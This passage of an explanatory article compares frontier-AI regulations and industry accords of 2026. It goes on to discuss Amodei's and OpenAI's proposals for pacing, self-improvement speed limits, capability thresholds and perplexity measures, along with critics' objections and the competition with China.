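| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | The company, by measurable criteria | Signatories promise to | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, and possible withdrawal of the model |
| California's SB 53 | The company | Yes | $1m per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The company | Yes | $1m, then $3m |
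| White House accord | Nobody | Not legally | None |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures could improve a company's risk estimates and bring them to directors' attention. But a company that ignored its auditor would face only criticism, possibly from Trump, who has dismissed calls for binding rules.

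### Stopping alone

Even a company with independent directors, honest estimates and on-site evaluators has to consider its competitors. Amodei described Anthropic's six-week delay as "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead, and a 90-day delay uses up all of it. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

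If every company waited 90 days, the leader would still be three months ahead, so each company might accept a delay it would refuse to make alone. But it would need to know that the others were waiting, and a rival can train a model in secret. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, give this uncertainty as a reason for shared standards. Embedded evaluators could confirm to each company that its rivals were waiting, which makes them more useful than their lack of formal power suggests.

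Companies that agree to slow down may also break competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are nevertheless planning a joint standards body for early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

### The proposals of 30 November 2026

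On 30 November, Amodei proposed solving the problem by law, and Altman and Brockman proposed standards that all developers share.

Amodei's outline for legislation has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes pacing as a power for regulators to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Once a model passed a threshold, regulators, who have no share in the company's profits, would decide whether its safeguards were good enough for the company to proceed.

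The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, with an exemption for safety research. techtrenches.dev objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as work on capabilities. One advantage of the rule over most thresholds is that 14 days is easy to measure and nobody has to estimate a risk.

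Altman and Brockman want shared capability thresholds and limits on how far AI may surpass people. These limits could rise as safeguards improve. They acknowledge in their essay that interpreting the standards will require "some degree of judgment". Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that the essay doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action by the companies combined with government intervention.

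OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) connects this idea to a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A perplexity of 10 means that a model predicting the next piece of text is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. But companies divide text into pieces differently, and predicting larger pieces is harder, so two equally capable models can have different scores. Diario TI reports that Pachocki admitted perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. Amodei nonetheless welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure.

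Both proposals have critics. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, wrote that Amodei's long discussion of controlling AI never addressed how to control the officials who could shut it down. He also fears that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* cites safety experts who think the plan is too weak to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for people to control.

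The objection about China is harder to answer. Amodei estimates, according to Freedom Bunker, that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the American companies trained three generations of models in a year and waited 60 days after each, they could lose up to six months of that lead. The real loss would be smaller, because other research would continue during each wait. Amodei replies, in thezvi's summary, that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

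Congress has so far passed nothing like either plan. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats will control both chambers from January and could pass a bill. The White House might not welcome it.
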